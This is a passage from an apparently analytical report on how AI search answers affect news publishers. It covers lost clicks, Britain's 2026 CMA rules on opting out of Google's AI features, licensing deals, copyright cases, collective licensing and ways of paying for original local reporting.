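Links in AI overviews received only about 8% of all clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. If that share holds for searches with an overview, about 0.03 of the 0.37 organic clicks per search came from the overview's links. Overviews removed 0.25 clicks per search, so people would have to use the links more than nine times as often to make up the loss. Doubling their use would recover about an eighth of it.

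A newspaper that loses a click may also get no link. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either an overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. Overviews had about nine sources each but showed only three until the user asked for more. When the researchers ran 100 searches twice at the same time, about a third of the pages appeared in only one of the two overviews.

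The effect on a newspaper's reputation is harder to measure, because a resident who subscribes in May might not remember seeing the paper's name in an AI answer in February. The answer can also hurt the paper's reputation if it puts the name beside a false statement that the paper never published.

### Wrong citations and copied stories

A link helps readers check an answer only if the linked page supports it. Sourcing was the most common problem in the European broadcasters' audit, and older research cited by Grossman and colleagues found that 25% of citations in AI search answers didn't support the sentence they were attached to. Both findings come from systems that developers have since replaced.

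Grossman and colleagues also give an example from December 2025. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that Paul had won. Someone who saw the links without opening them might have trusted the answer more because of them.

A citation can also support the answer but credit the wrong organisation, as when an overview links to the town forum that copied the library story.

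Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), met a similar problem when it drafted rules for Google. Its draft guidance referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google objected that this could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. In its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA dropped the phrase as ambiguous and accepted that it is technically hard to identify which sources contributed most.

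Google must now take reasonable steps to give clear and accurate credit for the content it uses. If it uses the forum post, it can comply by crediting the forum. To credit the newspaper, it would have to trace the fact back through the copies, which is difficult when the person who posted it didn't name a source.

### Whether better links bring more clicks

In June 2026 Google put more links inside its AI answers and added previews of the linked websites, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews*. More links won't necessarily bring more visits, since people who already have their answer may ignore the added links too.

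There is little public evidence on how attribution affects clicks. According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), which set out its draft rules that January, prominent and accurate attribution can significantly affect how often people click. The regulator relied on confidential submissions from publishers and gave no figures. Google argued that the attribution rule might reduce clicks, but it gave no public figures either.

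An overview's position on the page may matter more than the design of its links, since overviews at the top accounted for nearly all the lost clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Agarwal and Sen suggest that regulators consider where Google places overviews and whether people are likely to use the links. But moving overviews down might restore fewer clicks than the experiment implies, because Google may choose the position to suit the question.

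Researchers could test this with a browser extension like the one Agarwal and Sen used. It could randomly show people the same overview with small links, with large previews, or below the first ordinary result, then count their visits to outside sites.

Google has better evidence than it has published. It gave the CMA the results of its own randomised experiment comparing searches with and without AI overviews. Clicks to publishers' sites fell when an overview appeared, but the CMA removed the percentage from the public version of its consultation.

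### Refusing AI without leaving search

Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search results and AI answers, so a newspaper that blocks it disappears from Google's search results. The CMA found that Google supplied 37% of online referrals to a group of news publishers, more than all other outside sources combined, and concluded that publishers have no realistic option but to let Google copy their pages.

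A newspaper can therefore refuse AI use only if Google gives it a separate way to do so. Until June 2026, newspapers had three main controls, none of which worked well for this purpose.

| Control | AI uses it stops | Effect in search |
|---|---|---|
| Noindex | AI Overviews and AI Mode | The page disappears |
| Nosnippet | AI Overviews and AI Mode | The link stays but loses its descriptive text |
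| Google-Extended | Training future Gemini models and grounding the Gemini app's answers | None, according to Google |
| New switch, in testing from June 2026 | AI Overviews, AI Mode and overviews in Discover | The site loses visits from those features |

Nosnippet is an imperfect compromise, because people are less likely to click a link with no description. In research Google published in 2019, showing less detail in search results, much as nosnippet does, cut traffic to publishers by 45%. Google was campaigning against changes to EU copyright law at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the loss. Even half that loss would exceed the 16% of search visits that overviews removed in the earlier example. A newspaper that used nosnippet would probably suffer both losses, because Google could still write the overview from other sites.

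SCiDA, an academic project that compares digital regulation in Britain, Germany and the EU, agreed with the CMA that "compelled consent" was a central problem. It also reported that several people at the CMA's roundtable in February 2026 doubted that an opt-out would work and preferred structural separation.

Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler themselves and see in their own records how often each one visited. The CMA judged this about as effective as better controls but more expensive. Googlebot made about half of all crawler visits to websites in May 2025, and a second crawler making a similar number of visits would slightly raise costs for a vast number of sites. The CMA also noted that Google could pass pages between its own systems, so somebody would still have to check how it used them.

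### Britain's rules for Google

The CMA took about a year to go from a list of possible measures to binding rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The CMA publishes possible measures |
| 10 October 2025 | It gives Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set conduct rules |
| 28 January 2026 | It proposes rules on publishers' content |
| 3 June 2026 | It imposes the rules, and Google starts testing its new switch |
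| 3 December 2026 | Most of the rules take effect |
| 3 March 2027 | Deadline for letting publishers refuse page by page |

The rules cover answers shown to people in Britain, wherever the publisher is based. Google must let publishers keep their content out of both the training and the grounding of its AI, and it can't lower a site's ranking for refusing. The CMA also banned retaliation outside Britain, because publishers might fear losing their ranking in other countries.

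InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that site owners find the switch in Search Console, Google's free tool for monitoring a site's performance in search. Google tested it first with some British sites and plans to offer it worldwide, according to Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026).

Publishers won several changes between the draft and the final rules. The CMA extended the right of refusal to fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. It also introduced a binding duty to let publishers refuse page by page, despite Google's objection that it would have to crawl pages constantly. A newspaper will be able to keep an investigation out of AI answers while leaving its football reports in.

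The rules still leave gaps. Google doesn't have to remove text that its models have already learned. It can't get around a refusal, for example by paying another company to crawl the site, but it may use open datasets that already contain the site's articles. A publisher also can't refuse AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode. The CMA thought separate choices would make the controls too complicated, and Google said the two features increasingly worked as one.

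Publishers also get more data. Since 3 December Google has had to report British users' clicks from AI Overviews, as Dobler (2026) explains in *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen*. It must also label these visits, so a newspaper can check whether people who arrive from AI answers read more or subscribe more often than other visitors. That comparison would test Google's claim about "higher-quality clicks" better than time spent on a page would. But the data can't show how many people would have visited without an overview.

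Some publishers doubt they can trust Google to comply. The PPA, which represents British magazine publishers, asked for reliable guarantees that refusing carries no penalty and for a system that publishers could audit. The CMA decided against an independent audit at the start. It will review reports from Google every six months in the first year and can order an outside review if it has concerns.

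Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited sites less often if they refused Google-Extended, which gives some reason for caution. Agarwal and Sen also raise the possibility that appearing in AI answers could help a site's ordinary ranking over time. If so, a publisher that refused could slip down the results even if Google never deliberately penalised it.

Page-level refusal will let publishers test whether withholding articles from AI answers hurts their place in ordinary search results. A newspaper could choose 2,000 similar articles, withhold a random half from AI answers, and compare the two halves' rankings and search visits for several months. If the withheld half fell behind in ordinary results, refusal would be the likely cause.

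The rules had been in force for only two days by 5 December 2026, so it's too early to judge their effects. KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, objects that they don't address the source of Google's power, which is the agreements that make Google the default search engine on other companies' products. As long as those agreements keep most people on Google, publishers will still depend on it for readers.

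### Complaints in Europe and the United States

In July 2025 a group of publishers and advertisers complained to regulators in Britain and the EU that AI Overviews took publishers' content and visitors, according to Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control*.

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation later that year because it was concerned that publishers couldn't keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) suggests that the new switch may help Google address the first concern. In June 2026 the CMA still listed the investigation among the developments it was watching.

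American publishers have had less success. Abu-Fadel reported in October 2026 that Judge Amit Mehta had dismissed antitrust claims against Google by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns The Verge. Mehta also rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. If Google offers its switch worldwide as planned, American publishers will still gain a way to refuse, but they won't have the CMA's rules to stop Google from changing the switch later.

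Agarwal and Sen note that their experiment can't establish an antitrust violation. It shows that overviews reduce visits to websites, but a court would also have to define the market and decide whether Google had unlawfully excluded competitors.

### If one newspaper withdraws

Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it. If the local paper withholds its library story from AI answers, a radio station can still report the vote in its own words and credit the paper. Google can then write an overview from the station's page without breaking the CMA's rules, because the station hasn't refused.

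An example shows why a newspaper gains little by refusing alone. Suppose only two newspapers, A and B, cover a story that people search for 1,000 times. A ranks first and gets 120 visits from its ordinary link when there is an overview and 230 when there isn't, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Assume B ranks lower and gets 20 visits with an overview and 30 without. The overview's links bring another 30 visits, which the papers share equally if Google uses both. If both refuse, Google has no source and shows no overview.

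| Who refuses | Visits to A | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 135 | 35 |
| Only A | 120 | 50 |
| Only B | 150 | 20 |
| Both | 230 | 30 |

Paper A loses 15 visits if it alone refuses to appear in the overview, but gains 95 if B refuses too. B is better off staying in whatever A does. So the overview stays, although the two papers would get 260 visits between them without it and only 170 with it.

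Real stories are harder to withhold because dozens of sites may carry them, including some that never sent a reporter. A site that only rewrites other people's stories has little reason to refuse, and it may gain links each time an original publisher leaves. In Germany, too, the outlets that stayed out of Google News after 2014 bore most of the losses.

### If they all withdraw

If every publisher refused, Google would have a bigger problem, since chatbots in the BBC test were far less accurate without web search. A boycott by news publishers alone would probably do less damage, because Google's systems could still retrieve council minutes, press releases and forum posts.

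Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers may get worse if many good publishers withhold their work. Readers could be worse off if Google kept answering from the sources that remained. Grossman and colleagues say this dilemma already exists, because reputable publishers that restrict AI crawlers lose visibility and the answers lose good sources.

Google could avoid this by showing ordinary results when it lacks good sources. It rarely showed overviews for trending topics in December 2025, so it can withhold them. Publishers would then regain some visits, and readers would get links to the reporting instead of a poor summary.

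Publishers would also find a boycott hard to organise. Competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to one without a special exemption. Even with an exemption, publishers would need almost every site that carried the facts to join, and Google could break the boycott by offering one publisher a good enough deal.

### What the right to refuse is worth

These measures will probably restore little revenue by themselves. Better links might recover a small part of the lost visits, and a newspaper that refuses while others don't may lose a few more. But a newspaper can't easily charge for something that Google can take without its consent. In its consultation, the CMA made a more modest case for publisher control, calling it an "important precondition" for negotiating reasonable terms with Google.

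Publishers who can refuse may still not get paid. Two respondents, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and called for compulsory licensing. They pointed to EU copyright law, which gave publishers the right to refuse Google or demand a fee but left them too weak to use it well. The CMA plans to monitor whether publishers get fair payment and says it will bring forward further measures "if needed".

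Google would pay a publisher no more for access than it would lose if that publisher refused. A national newspaper's political coverage may be valuable to Google, but other outlets report most of the same facts. Publishers have more bargaining power if they have work that is hard to restate, such as a large archive or thousands of product tests.

The town's paper has the opposite problem. It may be the only source for why the council closed the library, but few people ask. If 500 residents asked in a year and each good answer was worth 5 cents to Google, losing the story would cost Google $25, less than the reporter's pay for an evening at the council.

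## Licensing deals and revenue sharing

Several large publishers now receive tens of millions of dollars a year from AI companies for access to everything they publish, although a single council story may be worth only a few dollars to an AI company. Most of the contracts are confidential, so the known figures come mainly from company accounts and press reports.

### The main deals

| Publisher | AI company | Reported payment | Term | Use covered |
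|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250 million in total | Five years | Answers and product development |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Three years | Meta's AI products |
| The New York Times | Amazon | About $20 million a year | Several years | Training, and excerpts and summaries in products such as Alexa |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year | Several years | Training and answers |
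| People Inc. | Meta | Undisclosed flat fee | Several years | Unlimited access |
| Condé Nast | Meta | Undisclosed | Several years | Undisclosed |
| Reach | Amazon | Depends on usage | Undisclosed | The Nova model and Alexa |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Live election results in Claude |

*Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed about 35 publishers, and gives the sums that OpenAI and Amazon pay. Meta started later, with seven deals in December 2025. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that the publisher's departing chief executive revealed the deal at a staff meeting in autumn 2026.

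Anthropic held out longest against licensing news. It maintained that American copyright law let it use news articles without a licence, and it signed its first deal with a news publisher only in November 2026, Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The deal let Claude show the Associated Press's election results, with credit, on the night of the midterms. According to *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to press it to negotiate, and Claude had struggled with questions about current events as a result.

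These payments could support a lot of reporting, but they are small compared with the publishers' total revenue. At $100,000 per reporter, Amazon's $20 million would pay for 200 reporters. The same $20 million is about 0.8% of The New York Times's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion. OpenAI's minimum payment to People Inc. is about 0.9% of that company's 2024 revenue of roughly $1.8 billion. News Corp could receive up to $100 million a year from OpenAI and Meta together, or 1.2% of its $8.5 billion revenue for its 2025 financial year.

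In the earlier worked example, AI Overviews eventually cost a publisher about 3.5% of its revenue. A licence worth 1% of revenue would replace less than a third of that loss. The licence would help profit more than revenue, because the publisher spends almost nothing extra to earn it. News Corp's two deals could bring in $25 million a quarter, more than the $18 million its News Media division earned in the third quarter of 2026. However, News Corp may credit some of the money to other divisions.

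The reported totals may not all be cash. Tobitt (2026) notes in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that many deals also let the publisher use the AI company's technology. Company accounts also don't always separate AI payments from other licensing. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors, so outsiders can't tell how much came from AI.

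Most deals combine a fixed payment with a variable one that depends on use, according to Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026, sees training becoming a smaller part of them. AI companies have already trained on years of old articles, but they still need newspapers' new ones.

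### How copyright sets the price

An AI company has little reason to pay for something it can legally take. Its offer to a publisher therefore depends partly on how likely it is to lose in court and how much it would then owe.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. It and the other news publishers in the case now assert rights in 10.8 million works, and they want damages for each article. American law normally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work, which would come to $8.1 billion. If OpenAI saw a 5% chance of owing that much, it could reasonably pay $405 million to end the case. The damages could be far lower, because a court may reject many of the claims or count a whole edition of a newspaper as one work.

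The main defence in such cases is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. Courts elsewhere apply different rules.

| Case | What the court had to consider | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (US, 2025) | Training on books | Fair use for books Anthropic bought, but not for those it downloaded from pirate sites |
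| Kadrey v. Meta (US, 2025) | Training on books from pirate sites | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented |
| Advance Local v. Cohere (US, 2025) | AI summaries of news articles | The judge let the publishers' claim go ahead |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Germany, 2025) | Song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorised and repeated | Infringement |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK, 2025) | Whether a trained image model is itself an illegal copy | It is not |
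| The New York Times v. OpenAI (US) | Training and retrieval with news articles | Pending in November 2026 |
| Danish publishers v. OpenAI | Training on Danish news | Announced in February 2026 |

The two American rulings on books narrowly favour AI companies. *Market Design for AI* points out that the judge in Meta's case said the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle its case, or about $3,000 a book. That price came from the piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award a newspaper for training on articles from its public website.

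Retrieval is harder to defend than training because an answer engine can fetch this morning's article and give readers a substitute for it, while a model that has learned from a million articles may never repeat any of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked the court in the New York Times case for permission to argue that OpenAI's training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, describes that filing and the 20 briefs that OpenAI quotes instead, all of which defend training. In their October 2026 brief, the publishers argue that neither practice is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

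The American government sided with OpenAI by telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. But in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Davies and Guaglione (2026) think court documents that became public in September 2026 could encourage more lawsuits and improve publishers' position in licensing talks.

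Even if publishers won their copyright cases outright, the facts they report would remain free to use without a licence. A licence is therefore worth most for work whose value lies in its wording or detail, and for fast, reliable access to new pages.

The law professor Matthew Sag doubts that licensing for training could ever work on a large scale. One article adds almost nothing to a model that learns from trillions of words, so its price should be close to zero. Even the whole archives that large publishers can sell are too small. Sag calculates that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. He finds the case for licensing retrieved articles more plausible.

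In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch objects to separating payment for training from payment for retrieval. She argues that retrieval would be useless without a model that had already learned to write from publishers' work, so a contract that pays only for retrieval leaves publishers unpaid for that earlier contribution. This is a reasonable argument about fairness but a weaker prediction of price, because an AI company keeps what its models have already learned even if a publisher walks away from the negotiation.

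### Fair use or property rights

Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argues that deciding after the fact whether copying was allowed, as fair use does, can be better for society than either full copyright or none. Gans assumes that AI companies train on work from too many owners to negotiate with them all. Full copyright then prevents useful training, and no copyright leaves authors unprotected when training hurts them.

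Suppose an AI company could train on two collections, and each would benefit society by $10 million. Using the first would cost its authors $2 million, and using the second would cost its authors $30 million. Lawmakers can't tell the collections apart when they write the law. With full copyright and no possibility of a deal, the company uses neither and society gains nothing. With no copyright, it uses both, for a net loss of $12 million. If the company expects a court to examine the harm later, it uses only the first, and society gains $8 million.

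This requires companies to predict what courts will decide, and the two rulings on pirated books show how hard that is. The harm from losing reporters would also be hard to prove in court, since it might take years to appear and have several causes. News Corp and The New York Times have negotiated deals, so Gans's assumption that negotiation is impossible fits the town's paper much better. Gans is one of the 20 parties whose support for fair use OpenAI quotes.

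*Market Design for AI* finds that free use would leave creators with too little reason to work, but that strict property rights fail too. Even when negotiating costs nothing, an AI company with few competitors can hold down the price it pays them.

Suppose one company buys ten stories for $500 each. An eleventh would cost $900 to report and would be worth $1,000 to the company. If the company has to pay every publisher the same price, buying the eleventh story at $900 means paying $400 more for each of the first ten. The eleventh would then cost the company $4,900 in total, so the company doesn't buy it and nobody reports it, even though it would be worth more than it cost to report.

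The paper's solution is an intermediary that negotiates for all the creators at once and divides the money according to what each contributed. This also answers part of Sag's objection. If losing all 500 publishers would cost an AI company $50 million a year, but losing one would barely affect it, each publisher could charge very little alone, while together they could ask for up to $50 million a year.

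In the model, the intermediary knows exactly what everyone contributed and always acts in their interest. The paper therefore presents it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy.

### Collective licences

The nearest real example is the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit called RSL until November 2026. It offers AI companies one licence for the work of all its members. Earlier in 2026, Reuters Institute reported that it had about 1,500 member media organisations. Membership has since grown to more than 3,000 media brands and publishers, according to 久遠 (2026), in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*.

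Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licensing scheme for AI content in November, for an answer engine called Scout. Its fee rises with its revenue (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) warns that only the richest AI companies can afford large one-off deals, and that such deals could keep new competitors out. A fee tied to revenue avoids this problem because a start-up with few users would pay little at first.

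The collective divides the fee according to how an answer uses each publisher's work and whether it gives credit. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that an article a system uses only to check a fact may earn less than one it draws on more heavily. That could hurt original reporting, because the most valuable part of a council story may be one fact that takes a single sentence to confirm.

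Almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, the DPCMO. It has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for the snippets in their results, but has no deal with most of the big AI companies. Its chief executive told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't deny training on Danish articles but won't pay for it. The DPCMO then sued OpenAI. Collective bargaining can stop an AI company from making separate deals with publishers, but it can't make the company buy a licence it believes it doesn't need.

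A third group, SPUR, writes shared technical standards and licence terms that members can use in their own negotiations, but it doesn't sell licences. Its founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and The Guardian. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* that more than 40 organisations joined in October 2026, including The New York Times and the news agency AFP.

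### Payment by crawl, by appearance and by answer

A publisher that licenses its work for a variable fee needs a way to measure how much of it an AI company uses. The simplest is to count crawls. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, whose network carries more than 20% of the web, began testing this in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, it can include an offer to pay. If it doesn't, Cloudflare replies with a "payment required" message and the publisher's price. Once the crawler accepts the price, it gets the page, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the publisher. The publisher can also let a particular crawler in free or block it.

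The publisher sets one price for its whole site, so an AI company pays the same to crawl a six-month investigation as a weather forecast. The number of crawls is also a poor measure of a page's usefulness. At a tenth of a cent per crawl, a story fetched once and used in 10,000 answers earns a tenth of a cent, while a page fetched 100 times and never used earns ten cents. Cloudflare has found that more than half of the visits from well-behaved crawlers fetch pages that haven't changed.

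In July 2026 Cloudflare announced a move from "Pay Per Crawl" to "Pay Per Use". Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes two trials. The search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their pages appear in its search results. With You.com, an AI agent can buy a single premium article when it needs one. Neither company has disclosed its prices, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*. A page that appears in Ceramic's results isn't necessarily useful in an answer, since a system may retrieve ten pages and rely on two.

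ProRata makes an AI search box for publishers' own websites. It sells an advertisement beside each answer, keeps half the money and divides the rest among the publishers whose work the answer drew on, using software to estimate how much each contributed. If an advertisement earns 10 cents and the software credits one newspaper with 60% of the answer and another with 40%, they get 3 cents and 2 cents. The Reuters Institute reported that ProRata had agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, though only about 150 had installed the search box.

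Marketplaces let publishers set prices for their content and sell it to several AI companies. TollBit charges publishers nothing to join and takes a cut of the fees it collects, according to Tech Policy Press' *Startup aims to help publishers collect fees from AI companies*. Microsoft opened its own marketplace with eight invited publishers, who have been trying to work out how to price an investigation differently from football scores. Digiday's *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?* presents this pricing by value as part of a wider shift from flat fees to payment by use. Pricing by value could greatly help original reporting if buyers agreed to pay more for it, but they can often get the same facts from a cheaper page.

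Google avoids the word "licensing", possibly because a licence could suggest that it needed permission. When it announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025, it described them as an extension of existing partnerships, most of which belong to Google News Showcase, a programme that pays publishers for selected stories. None of these schemes compensates publishers for lost visits, as Chan's royalty would.

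### One story and three outlets

Suppose the town's paper spends $600 of a reporter's time discovering the higher offer for the library. A regional news site and a radio station each rewrite the story for $20. Answers that use the story then bring in $900, which an AI company shares among the three outlets. The two rewriters have better-known websites, so each gets 40% of the citations and the paper gets 20%.

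If the company pays per citation, the paper receives $180 and loses $420, while each rewriter receives $360 and makes a $340 profit. The editor would make more money by dismissing the reporter and rewriting other people's stories, but then no one would report the original story.

An alternative is to pay each outlet for what it adds, which economists often measure with the Shapley value. An outlet's Shapley value is the average amount the total rises when it joins, taken over every order in which the outlets could join one at a time (six orders for three outlets).

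The result depends on what counts as a contribution. If the company looks only at the finished pages, any one of them is enough to answer the question, so the outlet counted first adds $900 and the others add nothing. Each outlet is first in two of the six possible orders, so each gets $300, and the paper still loses half of what it spent.

But the rewrites couldn't exist without the original. If the company takes that into account, the total stays at zero until the paper is added, and the paper gets the full $900. If the rewriters add something useful, such as a clearer explanation, they earn a share. Suppose the paper's report is worth $600 alone and $900 with at least one rewrite. The paper then adds $600 in the two orders where it comes first and $900 in the other four, so it gets the average, $800, and each rewriter gets $50.

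| Payment rule | Paper's profit | Each rewriter's profit |
|---|---|---|
| By citation | −$420 | +$340 |
| Shapley value of the three pages | −$300 | +$280 |
| Shapley value that traces the facts, if rewrites add nothing | +$300 | −$20 |
| Shapley value that traces the facts, if rewrites add something | +$200 | +$30 |

A Shapley value rewards original reporting only if somebody has worked out where the facts came from. A cruder test is to remove one page and check whether the answer gets worse. If three pages carry the same facts, no publisher would earn anything under this test, because the other two pages can always replace the one removed.

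Tracing a fact back through its copies to the original report is harder than calculating each source's value. Publication times would help, but an outlet could post one vague sentence early to claim the credit, and two reporters may have found the same fact independently. To calculate value, a company could estimate the result from a sample of the possible combinations of sources, which number 512 for an overview with nine sources, including the combination with none.

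Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, study how to pay creators who benefit from one another's work. They show that splitting a fixed pool in proportion to quality can leave creators endlessly changing how hard they work. They propose paying each creator a set fraction of the value of its own work, whatever the others do. The newspaper's income then wouldn't fall just because the radio station's copy improved. But the method depends on measuring quality, and they calculate total quality by adding up the quality of everyone's work. Three copies of the library story would count three times, even though residents learn the same thing from all of them.

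### Who gets left out

The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, interviewed or consulted more than 35 publishers, creators and licensing start-ups about the market for AI content licensing. Its *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* divides the market into large publishers with their own deals, intermediaries such as TollBit, and a majority who receive nothing. Local newspapers, regional broadcasters and non-English publishers are mostly in that majority. They include the outlets most likely to have the only reporter at a meeting.

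Small newspapers are missing from licensing deals for practical reasons as well as for lack of bargaining power. A lawyer may charge more to negotiate a contract than a small paper could earn from it. An AI company also has to spend about as much time negotiating with a paper that has three reporters as with one that has 300.

Licensing deals haven't protected publishers from losing visits. According to TollBit's figures in Price's article, the share of people who clicked through from AI services fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025 for publishers with deals, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Radsch writes that the advantage of having a deal had "essentially evaporated", which goes too far, since publishers with deals still had almost five times the click-through rate of the others. But publishers with deals tend to be famous, so people may have clicked on their links more often even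 without a deal.

Radsch's other main concern is that the companies taking publishers' readers also run the marketplaces where publishers sell their work. Microsoft has both an answer engine and a marketplace. It benefits from low prices when it buys content, and it sees what every publisher on its marketplace charges. It could also set marketplace rules that favor its own products, though nobody has shown that it does. Independent marketplaces avoid this conflict for now, but most depend on venture capital, and a large AI company could buy them.

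Free copying also competes with paid access. The Open Markets Institute reports that the share of AI crawler visits that ignored websites' restrictions rose from 3.3% to 12.9% in six months. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI agents are coming for news* quotes the argument that a fair market can't develop beside a black market. A company that takes pages without paying has lower costs than one that buys licences, so even a company that would rather pay may hesitate if its competitors don't.

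### The case for waiting

Voluntary licensing for AI barely existed before 2023 but has grown quickly since. Copyright Agency's *New UK report shows how publishers are licensing for AI* (2026) describes a British report from early 2026, which concluded that the market was already established for both training and retrieval and forecast that the number of active publishers would almost double within the year. According to Library Learning Space, the report also found that licences for retrieval were increasing rapidly, and warned that uncertainty about government policy might be holding the market back. If so, a badly designed law could do more harm than waiting a few years to legislate.

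Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press supports this view. Anthropic had refused to pay, but it signed without a court order, apparently because it wanted something it couldn't get as reliably from crawling. Collective licences could also bring in smaller publishers without a new law, since a newspaper can join the Internet Licensing Collective without negotiating anything itself.

In one very optimistic forecast, Mather Economics, a firm that sells analysis to publishers, estimates that collective licensing could bring them 15–35% of AI companies' revenue, or $1.5–3.5 billion for every $10 billion earned. By comparison, the News Corp, New York Times and People Inc. deals whose values are known total roughly $136 million a year. Mather's estimate relies partly on how much models improve with more training data. That improvement better reflects what all the text is worth together than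 what an AI company will pay when it expects to use much of the text for free.

The British evidence is also about publishing in general. All the major academic publishers there expected to be selling AI licences by the end of 2026, but a scientific publisher with thousands of journals has a large archive that nobody else can supply. A weekly newspaper has neither such an archive nor the lawyers to negotiate a deal, so the market could double every year without funding any reporting on local councils.

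### Whether the money pays for reporting

None of the reported terms of these deals requires a publisher to spend the money on reporters. The publisher can use a licence fee to repay debt, pay dividends or make up for falling print sales.

A fixed fee gives a publisher more money but no extra reason to report. If People Inc. hired 50 journalists, its minimum payment from OpenAI would stay the same until the contract came up for renewal. It might then get a better price, but it would have to pay the journalists in the meantime.

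Payment by use encourages publishers to produce whatever AI answers draw on most. For Meta, that may be shopping advice. David Buttle, a publishing consultant, told Davies that good product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features, which makes Condé Nast a natural partner. Buttle also told the Reuters Institute that publishers should offer more analysis and opinion and perhaps cut back on straightforward reporting, because licensed material from news agencies would meet the demand for basic facts. That may be good advice for a magazine, but it is less helpful in towns that news agencies don't cover.

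Suppose a council reporter costs $60,000 a year and writes 150 stories, or $400 a story. If an AI company pays half a cent each time an answer uses a story, the story has to appear in 80,000 answers to cover its cost. If only 500 residents ask about it, the story earns $2.50. Even if the payment scheme traced every fact to the right newspaper, the paper would still need to find the other $397.50 elsewhere.

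An AI company could instead pay for coverage in advance. Anthropic's deal for election results comes close, because the Associated Press has people collect vote counts from local officials. A company could sign similar contracts with local papers to attend council meetings that nobody else covers, and pay for each meeting however few people ask about it. At $60,000 each, 200 reporters would cost $12 million a year, which is less than OpenAI pays People Inc.

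## Public funding, levies and bargaining laws

If no AI company will pay for the council reporter, a government could. The main economic argument for public money, which predates answer engines, is that news is a public good, and markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Economists use the term for something with two properties, and published reporting has both. Once a reporter has published the reason for the library sale, another resident can learn it without leaving less for anyone else, and the newspaper can't stop people from passing it on.

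Suppose the story costs $600 to report. It is worth $1 each to 1,000 residents and 25 cents each to another 2,000, or $1,500 in all. With a perfect paywall and a price of $1, the newspaper would earn $1,000 and cover its costs, but 2,000 residents would miss a story that they could read at no extra cost to the newspaper. If an answer engine gave everyone the facts for free, all 3,000 would benefit, but the newspaper might earn nothing and stop covering the council. A tax of 20 cents per resident would pay for the story and let everyone read it.

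Nobody knows what a story is worth before a reporter finds it, but somebody still has to decide how much reporting to fund, and that person may be someone the reporter is investigating.

| Scheme | What sets the amount | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Public broadcaster | A licence fee or the national budget | The law that created the broadcaster |
| Press subsidy | The national budget | A formula, which a state agency applies |
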